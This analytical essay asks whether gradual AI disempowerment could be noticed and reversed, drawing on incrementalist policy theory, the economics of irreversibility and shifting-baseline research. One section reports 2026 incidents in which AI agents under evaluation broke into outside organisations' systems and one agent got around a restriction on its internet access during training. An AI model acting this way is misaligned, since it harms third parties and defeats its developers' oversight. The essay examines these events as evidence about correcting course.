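# Can gradual AI disempowerment be corrected along the way? Trial and error, ratchets and shifting baselines

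## The claim that slow change can be corrected, and the case against it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps of AI adoption. The term comes from a January 2025 paper, whose conference version is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025). People who worry about AI often contrast it with the older picture of a machine that breaks free and seizes power, which would leave no second try. A slow loss seems to allow many tries, because people can watch what happens, decide that they dislike it and go back. Researchers disagree about whether people could in fact go back.

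In a hypothetical office, twenty caseworkers decide claims for housing support. In the first year, the office has an AI system draft letters, and the caseworkers correct each draft. The system then starts recommending whether to grant or refuse each claim, and a caseworker signs the recommendation. At first the caseworkers check every recommendation against the file, but after some months in which the system is nearly always right, most of them check only the ones that look odd. Finally, the office lets the system decide routine claims and keeps five people for appeals.

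Hardly anyone would object while the system only drafts letters, because the letters improve and the office could drop the system the next morning. Once the system recommends decisions, a caseworker may feel uneasy, but she has no failure to point to and can still do the whole job by hand. Once it makes the decisions, some claimants have real grievances, but each can appeal only his own case. The office could still take the work back, but it would have to hire fifteen people, find money that has since gone elsewhere, and ask the five who stayed to train the new staff.

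An AI system may go from recommending to deciding before any manager approves the change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's own outputs drive that rate. So even if a check at launch finds that no single answer can do much harm, later use will change how much harm an answer can do.

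The effect on the caseworkers' skill is less clear. According to *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), people who delegate work also give up chances to learn, but someone who drafts less may get better at supervising. In one of the paper's examples, two learning histories leave people with the same unaided accuracy of 68% but able to catch different AI failures, and this difference reverses which way of dividing the work is better next. An office that tracked only its staff's overall accuracy would not know how well they caught the system's mistakes.

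### What keeps institutions on people's side

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. A firm cannot run without workers, and a state cannot run without people who pay taxes and broadly consent to its rule, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably well off. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes it, even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone. A state that lives on taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have a say, much like rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Organisations that decline to replace people lose ground to those that do.

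Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" and answer "Not necessarily." If citizens try to protect their economic position through law and public opinion, the firms that gain from replacing workers have a motive to influence both, and more money to do it with as they grow richer. The process people want to stop therefore also puts pressure on the tools they would use to stop it. This shows that people could notice the problem and still fail to stop it, but not how often they would fail.

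Their argument also distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks while their living standards may hold or even rise. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer command the resources they need, in the extreme case even to survive. The difference matters a great deal for correction because people whose incomes are rising have little reason to be alarmed by a shrinking share of control, so relative disempowerment can go a long way without hurting them. The harm from absolute disempowerment is unmistakable, but by the time it occurs people have little bargaining power left.

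*Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that intervention is possible now, and its proposals depend on that. It proposes metrics of human and AI influence, human oversight of key decisions, a progressive tax on AI revenue, and faster and more representative democratic processes. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the paper's argument and thinks it understated. He doubts that the oversight rule would hold, because an overseer who cannot judge the decisions and slows everything down by arguing is likely to be replaced.

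### The case for slowness

The argument that slow change can be corrected is that it gives people repeated evidence of harm and repeated chances to act. If a housing office that has replaced its caseworkers with AI wrongly refuses claims in March, it will do so again in April, and a neighbouring office that kept its caseworkers shows how people would have decided similar claims. Contracts run out, budgets come up every year, and voters can remove a government that has failed to act. Since each step is small, a wrong one does little harm, and people can learn from it before they take the next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect societies to adapt in broadly this way. If they are right, gradual disempowerment would be a series of ordinary policy problems rather than a catastrophe.

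Even writers who take the risk of catastrophe seriously accept part of the claim that slow change can be corrected. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegating work to AI does not disempower people as long as they have a realistic way to reverse it through effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

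The fullest informal debate is in the comments on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*'s companion post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter asks what would stop a politician from winning on the complaint that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues to AI gods. The commenter expects power to concentrate among shareholders or rulers, who would at least be human, and wants one concrete story in which every step is plausible and no person ends up in charge. That seems a fair demand. A co-author replied that serious disempowerment was conceivable even if none of the commenter's background assumptions fully broke down, which is a weaker answer than the story requested.

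Other commenters expect AI itself to help. If an assistant does what its user wants, the user can ask it what is coming and, if the news is bad, what to do about it. The answer might include new ways for people to coordinate. One objection is what a commenter calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" (Steven Byrnes's phrase), which holds that an assistant serving the preferences of unwise people will not supply the wisdom they lack. For example, if a user would rather not challenge the status quo, the assistant won't challenge it either. Another commenter, borrowing from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replies that people who ignore good advice suffer a one-time loss of influence, while those who take it keep theirs. But if only 1% of people listened, that loss could still be a hundredfold.

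I think the crux is what the early evidence would look like.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which the first firms and politicians to adopt AI succeed, and their rivals copy them. When a board later tries to overrule its AI, the share price falls because the AI's strategy really was better. Only after that do signs appear that the results have drifted away from what is good for people. Society gets the repeated evidence that optimists expect, but for a long time that evidence favours continuing. Nobody has observed this scenario, but it illustrates that the case for slowness depends on harm showing up early, and in something that people watch.

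People may also stay visibly present while they lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. A visitor to the housing office would still see caseworkers at their desks, even if the caseworkers' own judgement now played little part in decisions.

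### Five steps and a deadline

Correction takes five steps. People notice a harm, trace it to its cause, agree to act, act, and restore what they lost or an acceptable substitute. In the housing office, someone notices that refusals have risen, and someone shows that the AI system caused the rise, not a change in the rules. Managers and their ministry agree to change course, the office withdraws the system, and claimants again get decisions from people who understand their cases. Even if the withdrawal goes well, restoration can fail if nobody is left who can judge a difficult claim.

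Accounts of disempowerment tend to run separate steps together, so it helps to distinguish them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes a chain in which delegation weakens human capacity, weakened capacity makes it impossible to contest decisions, and the loss then becomes irreversible. Each link could be weak, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step in such a chain needs its own argument, since evidence for one does not support the whole chain. Even a co-author of the original gradual disempowerment paper, in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, does not fully accept that lost skills must lead to total disempowerment.

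The steps also take time, and the time available has a limit. Correction succeeds only if

delay in noticing + delay in agreeing + delay in acting < *T*

where *T* is the time from the start of the harm until undoing it costs more than people can pay. Tracing the cause belongs to the delay in noticing, and restoration to the delay in acting. Suppose the housing office needs eighteen months to see the pattern and find its cause, a year to agree, and a year to hire and train. That makes three and a half years. If the last experienced caseworkers leave after five years, the office recovers. If they leave after three, it does not, even though nobody was especially careless.

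If everything in the three-year case happens at half speed, *T* doubles to six years. If the harm also takes twice as long to notice, the delays total five years and the office recovers in time. But a fainter harm may take much more than twice as long to notice. If noticing takes five years, the delays total seven, and the office misses its deadline by more than before. Slowness helps when it moves the deadline back further than it lengthens the delays, and neither side of the debate can assume that in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle losses of control in military AI may escape detection until people have already ceded authority. It proposes following the same systems over years, which would shorten the delay in noticing.

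*T* is not a fixed date either. A change becomes harder to undo as staff leave and other organisations come to rely on the new arrangement. Meanwhile, people may lose the income to pay for a reversal and the power to make others accept one. The deadline can also arrive abruptly, as in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, where small harms weaken a society until a further shock breaks it.

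Sienicki and Sienicki treat a related problem as a comparison of two rates. They define a gap, *G*, between what AI systems can consequentially do and what society can do to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They caution that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin while a constant one may already be unsafe. Both cautions apply equally to the delay condition. People can use the inequality to identify which delays to look for, but not to predict whether they will meet the deadline.

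### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Kulveit and colleagues describe an "effectively irreversible" loss. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similarly broad category. It counts being "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features of a systemic risk, as Chin (2025) reports in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Such wording covers three different situations.

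A loss can be physically impossible to undo. Human extinction is the plain case.

A loss can be possible to undo, but only with more harm or expense than people can or will bear. A country that runs its hospitals and power grid on AI could switch the systems off, but people would die while it relearned the work. The deadline *T* refers to this kind of irreversibility, so it depends on how much people are able and willing to bear. An expense that prevents one office from reversing a change may be trivial for a national government.

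People might also be able to undo the loss but no longer want to. 80,000 Hours grants that humanity might one day be happy to hand the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. If people reached that view freely and with good information, it is hard to say what would need correcting. But the same profile describes media companies using AI to make ever more addictive content, which reshapes what people prefer. If people are content only because the process changed their preferences, their contentment is poor evidence that the process went well. Correction would then fail because people would not notice a problem and agree to fix it, even though they still could.

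### How fast "gradual" could be

Gradual change happens without a sudden jump, but it can still be fast. Mowshowitz compares it to "slow takeoff", a term for AI progress that has no sudden leap but may still take only a handful of years. He cites Benjamin Todd's suggestion that gradual disempowerment could happen over five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He also quotes the researcher known as davidad, who puts an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. On davidad's estimates, control would be lost years before extinction, so people who waited for the worst harm before acting would be too late.

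These are personal forecasts, and the speed of delegation is hard to measure. A count of organisations that use AI would treat the housing office the same whether it used AI to draft letters or to refuse claims. A useful measure would track who makes the decision, how often a person overturns it, and whether the organisation could still do the work without AI. The office needed three and a half years, which leaves little room within a five-year horizon, and most public institutions would take longer than a year to agree on anything so contentious.

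## How trial and error corrects mistakes, and the conditions it needs

The hope that people can reverse a gradual loss of influence draws on an older theory of how societies learn. Its main proponents wrote about economic policy, nuclear power and irrigation schemes. They held that nobody can foresee the full effects of a policy or a technology, so people should proceed in ways that reveal mistakes early and limit the damage. They were also fairly candid about when this approach fails.

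### Learning from small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper applied trial and error to politics during the Second World War. He opposed "utopian social engineering", the attempt to remodel a whole society from a blueprint, and proposed piecemeal engineering instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time to address a concrete problem, such as unemployment, and keeps adjusting the institution in light of the results. A reformer who changes many institutions at once cannot tell which change had which effect.

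Popper, quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*, describes the reformer as "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". This requires someone to state the expected results beforehand. A housing office that adopts AI without saying how many claims it expects to refuse will find it hard to judge whether the actual number is a mistake.

Popper also thought trial and error requires people to be free to complain. Authoritarian planners suppress criticism, so they lose information they need to see that their plans are failing. He valued elections mainly as a regular, peaceful way to remove bad rulers, and he preferred two-party systems because voters can more easily see whom to blame. Yet he could misjudge whether a change was piecemeal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote these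 works.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case for everyday administration in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He imagines an official who must set policy on inflation. In principle, the official could rank every value at stake, list every possible policy from strict central control to a completely free market, and calculate the best one, but nobody has the time or knowledge for that. Lindblom's official instead picks a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Past experience is a fair guide to small changes. The official can also check each prediction before taking the next step, and can often fix an error quickly.

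Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Lindblom's method also relies on "partisans", the groups that a policy is likely to affect, to push back and adjust to one another. An official doesn't have to think of every value at stake if someone will defend each one. This assumes that these groups have the means to push back.

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, applied the reasoning to dangerous technology in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), which he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He objected to the demand that a technology be guaranteed against error before anyone tries it, a standard he thought the steam engine would have failed. Early models are unreliable, and people make them safer by using them and fixing what goes wrong, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected.

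Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which prevents harms, from resilience, the capacity to overcome them once they occur. Guarding against every conceivable harm uses up resources that people would need to respond to one they didn't foresee. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he judged that resilience is usually better, though he agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

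Wildavsky did not want to rely on resilience alone, because too many harms at once would overload people's ability to respond. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner argue that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

Wildavsky's idea of resilience also requires variety. He opposed a ban on nuclear power but wrote that he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, since a country with several sources of energy can fall back on the others if one fails. By the same reasoning, a country can more safely let some housing offices automate their decisions if others keep their caseworkers, because those offices can serve as a comparison and a fallback.

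### Four conditions

These authors rely on four conditions: steps are small, feedback is quick and easy to interpret, the people affected can object, and people can reverse the choice. Each condition is harder to meet than it looks, even though gradual AI adoption seems to meet all four.

A step is small if an error in it does little damage. One office that automates routine claims takes a small step. But if a supplier updates a system that three hundred offices use, the step is three hundred times as large, even though each office may not notice the change.

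Feedback is readable if people can tell what caused it. The housing office learns within weeks that costs have fallen, but it may take years to learn that its staff can no longer judge difficult claims. Appeals help, but they come only from claimants who have the energy to file them.

A change can reduce people's ability to object to it. A caseworker who thinks the system is too harsh can say so at a staff meeting. After she loses her job, she can no longer do that, though she can still write to a newspaper. Even if people notice the harm and object, they still need a way to reverse the change, so strength in one condition cannot fully make up for the absence of another.

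### Drift and delayed harm

In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that Lindblom's method of small steps suits only stable conditions, in which the results of present policy are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the available means of solving them change little over time. AI makes this stability requirement hard to meet. When officials move from a system that drafts letters to one that decides claims, they face different problems, and their experience with the first system may be of little use with the second.

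The sociologist Amitai Etzioni raised a different objection in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967). He argued that without a broader decision about direction, a series of small steps amounts to drift, because each step may be sensible even though nobody chose where they lead. He added that bargaining among affected groups favours the powerful and under-represents people who are poor or unorganised. His remedy was to alternate close work on the next step with a wider review of the whole course. The housing office could ask each year whether the latest change saved money, and also whether it still wants people to decide claims.

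In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom answered the charge of inertia by arguing that a quick succession of small steps can change a society faster than rare, drastic reforms, which opponents often block. This is a good answer, but it makes gradual AI disempowerment more worrying, because it means small steps can take a society a long way quickly. Lindblom also conceded that adjustment among groups works poorly on what he called grand issues, such as the distribution of wealth and power, which people seldom seriously contest. Whether people keep their influence is a grand issue, but people in offices encounter it as a series of ordinary questions about software.

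Later experience supports Lindblom's criticism of full analysis more than it supports his own strategy. According to *Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing*, the evidence for that criticism has grown stronger since 1959. His complete strategy has almost disappeared, although its main rules of thumb are thriving in many applied fields.

Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner's *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979) argues that feedback from small steps can be misleading, because some harms appear only past a threshold and others only after a delay. If the caseworkers' skills take three years to decay and the office reviews the system every six months, its first five reviews may all be favourable. In such cases, a long run of good results makes people more confident without making the next step safer. To know whether they face such a case, people need a theory of how the harm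 builds up, which incrementalism was supposed to make unnecessary.

A defender can reasonably reply that a rough theory is enough. If the office knows that skills might fail, it can have caseworkers decide a sample of claims unaided and track how well they do, without having to predict when the failure will come. But this still requires anticipation, because somebody has to think of the harm before it shows up in the results.

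### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, thought the central difficulty was timing. His "dilemma of control", from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know its harms. By the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could have changed its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution and the lead in the petrol. Later the harms were obvious, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things.

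According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. People also lose control over the technology through that same process.

Collingridge did not expect prediction to improve enough to solve this. He advised people to choose paths where "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and costs little to put right. According to Genus and Stirling, in practice this means keeping several technical options alive, preferring many small units to a few large ones, choosing low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and continuing to scrutinise well-established technologies. Collingridge studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, all of which had long lead times and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. Such projects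 may save money through their size once they run, but their mistakes are very expensive to undo.

He also described how planners can create the need they predict. Energy planners assume that demand will grow and build generous capacity just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks right. A ministry could repeat this "hedging circle" with AI. If it expects AI to decide most claims, it may stop training caseworkers, and the resulting shortage will make the AI necessary.

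Croy agrees that easy correction is valuable but doubts that Collingridge can justify paying for it. Monitoring and keeping alternatives ready both cost money, and the errors may turn out to be rare or trivial. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since people had neither the foresight nor the instruments. So someone who knows nothing about the future cannot know how much to spend on flexibility. Advice to "keep your options open" is not enough, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and people need to know which ones they will want.

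Croy's solution is to treat prediction as a matter of degree. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. When little is known, he would develop varied alternatives, including some that are easy to correct. His objection to Collingridge's advice is weaker for delegation to AI, because people can already name an option they may want later, the ability to do the work without the system. They can also estimate the cost of keeping that ability from what caseworkers earn.

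### What the ability to undo is worth

Economists have worked out how much flexibility is worth. Suppose that a step gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4. If the step is permanent, its expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

Now suppose that people can undo a bad result, so that they lose 20 in total instead of 100. The expected value rises to

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52.

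The difference, 32, is the most anyone should give up in advance for the ability to undo the step. People with at least rough probabilities can use this calculation to answer Croy's question of how much flexibility to secure.

The figure of 52 assumes that people always recognise a bad result in time. If they do so only with probability *q*, the average loss in the bad case is 20*q* + 100(1 − *q*), and the whole step is worth 20 + 32*q*. The step is worth 36 if people catch half the bad results, and 20 if they catch none, which is the same as a permanent step even if undoing it would have been easy. An office that keeps its old procedures but never checks whether it needs them gets no benefit from the effort of keeping them.

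Reversibility also makes people willing to take worse gambles. If the good result has a probability of only 0.4, a permanent step is worth −20 and people should refuse it, but a step they can undo is worth 28 and they should accept it. If they wrongly believe that a permanent step can be undone, they will accept a bad gamble. The argument that slow change is correctable therefore carries a risk, because people who rely on it will take steps they would otherwise refuse.

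In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land now or wait to learn more about its value. They showed that the prospect of learning more counts against an irreversible choice, even for someone who does not mind risk. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, Claude Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

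In the original example, somebody who could learn the result before acting would take the step only when it was good, for an expected value of 60 rather than 52. Watching a neighbouring office's trial first is therefore worthwhile if waiting loses less than 8. But if all the offices wait for one another, nobody learns anything, as Wildavsky complained.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this tradition to AI most fully in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. New methods may appear suddenly, but companies must turn them into products, and people must then change their habits, workplaces and laws. The gains from electric power took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to appear in productivity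 statistics, because factories had to reorganise their whole layout to benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against mistaking use of AI for dependence on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are two years old, so they don't show how fast AI is spreading today. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument more on the time organisations need to adapt.

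They expect particular caution where errors are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far engineers could expand each round of testing. Epic, a health-records company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already spotted the condition. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part.

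In these cases the failure was easy to recognise once it happened. A car crashed, a patient had sepsis, or a share price collapsed within minutes, so people could compare the system's performance with a result that nobody disputed. A loss of human influence doesn't produce such a clear result.

Narayanan and Kapoor collected about fifty cases where machine learning is used to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that modern AI spreads slowly where the stakes are high. But these cases also show that organisations will let a formula shape consequential decisions long before they adopt advanced AI, so the slow spread of new models does not by itself mean that people are slow to delegate.

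Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to penalise companies whose AI is poorly controlled, because a system that makes too many errors is bad for business. They cite self-driving cars, where careful companies have fared better than careless ones. They contrast this with social media, where companies bear much less of the harm their products cause and so have less financial reason to prevent it. Gradual disempowerment looks more like social media in this respect. If a housing office's staff lose their judgement, neither the supplier nor the office suffers much at first, and the office may even save money.

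For harms that get through, they recommend resilience. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan includes a free press and equitable labour markets among the foundations that governments should protect. He argues that restricting access to AI would make shocks more sudden when they came, and that if defences against superintelligence concentrated power, they would leave society less resilient. Like Wildavsky, he wants people to keep a general ability to respond, but in the same slides he describes some of the foundations of democracy as weakened by AI.

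In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster change, the two authors have since agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it in the near future. Their case for adaptation is therefore strongest for the early stages of delegation.

### Iterative deployment and the pauses of 2026

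OpenAI has long used a version of the trial-and-error argument to explain why it releases its models. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argues that gradual releases give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it while the stakes are fairly low, and that the company can use what it learns from each release to improve the next. OpenAI added that it might change course if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Gradual release satisfies Popper's demand for repeated experiments, but the company that runs the experiments also profits from continuing them.

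An incident in July 2026 tested this argument. According to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It then restarted that run and, on September 3, began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

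Anthropic had a similar problem. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

After OpenAI's restart, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access on September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models where this involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had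 additional safeguards. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These events partly support the optimists. Two companies in fierce competition gave up training or testing time within weeks of discovering a serious failure. The new incident in September suggests that the August measures were inadequate, but it also led OpenAI to a broader pause, as one would hope if the company was learning from its errors.

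However, the conditions for correction were unusually good. The attack on Hugging Face had a clear date and victim, and the victim went public before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI could pause its training runs and later resume them without anyone else's agreement. But even though a breach is a distinct event that leaves evidence, Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest of its misconfigured tests.

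Suppose instead that caseworkers across a country gradually stop checking what their AI systems recommend. No outside company would report an intrusion, and the supplier could truthfully say that its system was working as designed. Pausing training would not help, since the harm would come from how offices used the systems they already had. The events of 2026 give no reason to think that such a harm would have stopped anyone's work within weeks.

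People could make correction more likely by deciding beforehand what would count as an alarm. A ministry could plant known errors in a sample of recommendations each month and agree to suspend automated decisions if caseworkers caught fewer than, say, eight in ten. The day the test failed would then serve as a date for the harm.

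## Noticing slow change: shifting baselines and normalization

A test with planted errors gives caseworkers a standard written in advance, but people usually judge change by comparing the present with what they remember as normal. Their idea of normal shifts as conditions change. This shifting baseline threatens the first step of correction, noticing the problem, because people who compare each year only with the last few can miss a very large loss.

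The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists tend to treat the stocks they saw at the start of their careers as the natural state and measure later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, stocks have fallen further, and the younger scientists measure from that lower level. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and complained that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets. Scientists had no way to include such stories in their calculations, even when the stories were the best evidence of past stocks.

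In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues divided shifting baseline syndrome into two kinds. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions used to be like. This may happen to a caseworker who joins the housing office after the AI system has begun deciding claims. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and believe that things were always as they are now. An example is a colleague who once checked every file but now remembers only ever checking the unusual ones. She could tell the new caseworker what has changed only if she remembered it herself.

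### Evidence from fish and birds

In a 2005 study, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing grounds as young fishers did. On their best day, they had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young fishers had on theirs.

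The record catches are weaker evidence than they look, because older fishers have had more time to set records and to exaggerate them. The answers about depleted species are more direct evidence of the syndrome, because few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

Young fishers may also notice that a species is scarce but assume that it always was. In Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older beach-seine fishers recognised that one species of shark was overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Fishers who believe this see no loss to correct.

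Photographs can show how large an overlooked change was. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) studied pictures of the largest fish caught on day trips from Key West, displayed on a board after each trip. Using the boards for scale, she measured 1,275 fish and estimated their weights from their lengths. The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007, mostly because small snappers had replaced large groupers and sharks. Bans on catching some of the biggest species explain part of the drop, but a significant decline in size remained when she excluded those species.

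The price of a fishing trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day, adjusted for inflation, for half a century, even as the fish that anglers caught became much smaller. The number of trips and passengers also stayed about the same from 1982 to 2006. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline. But she measured fish and prices and did not ask customers what they expected, so it could also mean that people mainly pay for a day at sea. In either case, anyone who judged the reef by the demand for fishing trips would have seen nothing wrong.

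Studies of birds have produced mixed results. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) found evidence of the syndrome among the public. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), older participants were more likely to know how house sparrows and tree pipits were declining and to support conserving them. A few people judged present numbers well but remembered no change, which is called personal amnesia.

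People who work with birds did much better. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) is based on interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor or manage birds in England. Experience made no significant difference to how common they thought six species were, had been at their peak, or ought to be. The effects were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger sample had confirmed them. These people may do better because they work with long-running bird counts, though the interviews did not test this.

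Memory of past conditions can fade much faster in an office than in a fishing village. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about a third of the original group remains after five years. A ministry could therefore experience generational amnesia within the five to ten years that Benjamin Todd suggests gradual disempowerment might take.

### Weather, frogs and frozen lakes

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, matching about two billion tweets from the United States to local temperatures. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but this reaction faded if similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. The pattern implied that people based their idea of normal on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. Because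 that baseline moves so quickly, the warming that climate models project for this century would hardly ever seem remarkable.

People still minded the extremes, however. In extreme heat or cold, the tone of their tweets stayed negative even after they had stopped mentioning the weather. "People seem to be getting used to changes they'd prefer to avoid," Moore told UC Davis, her university. But Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study did not show any effect on what people believe about climate change. Those beliefs also depend on politics and on how much people think scientists agree. Someone can get used to hot summers and still know from other sources that the climate is warming.

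Moore called her result "a true boiling-frog effect", after the story that a frog will sit in slowly heated water until it dies. Real frogs generally do not. In 1869, the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs whose brains he had removed stayed in the warming water, while intact frogs tried to escape. Some experimenters in the 1870s reported that intact frogs also stayed if the heating was slow enough. But according to the zoologist Victor Hutchison, frogs in water that warms by about 1°C a minute become more and more active and jump out if they can. Frogs have the advantage that water above a certain temperature harms them however warm it was before, while people who lose influence may feel no such fixed limit.

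The way a record presents slow change also affects whether people notice it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, some participants saw a town's winter temperatures over the years and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The trends in the two sets of data were equally strong. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data rated climate change's effect on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a post about the study, they also thought the temperature had changed more. Follow-up work suggested that yes-or-no data makes a gradual trend look like a sudden break.

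A ministry could use this to report how much it delegates to AI. Alongside the average share of decisions that people make, it could publish a yearly list of the offices where a person still read the file before every refusal. This yes-or-no format draws attention but loses some accuracy, since the sudden break in the lake data was an illusion. It can also reveal a change late, since a lake may freeze every winter through years of warming.

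### When the standard itself moves

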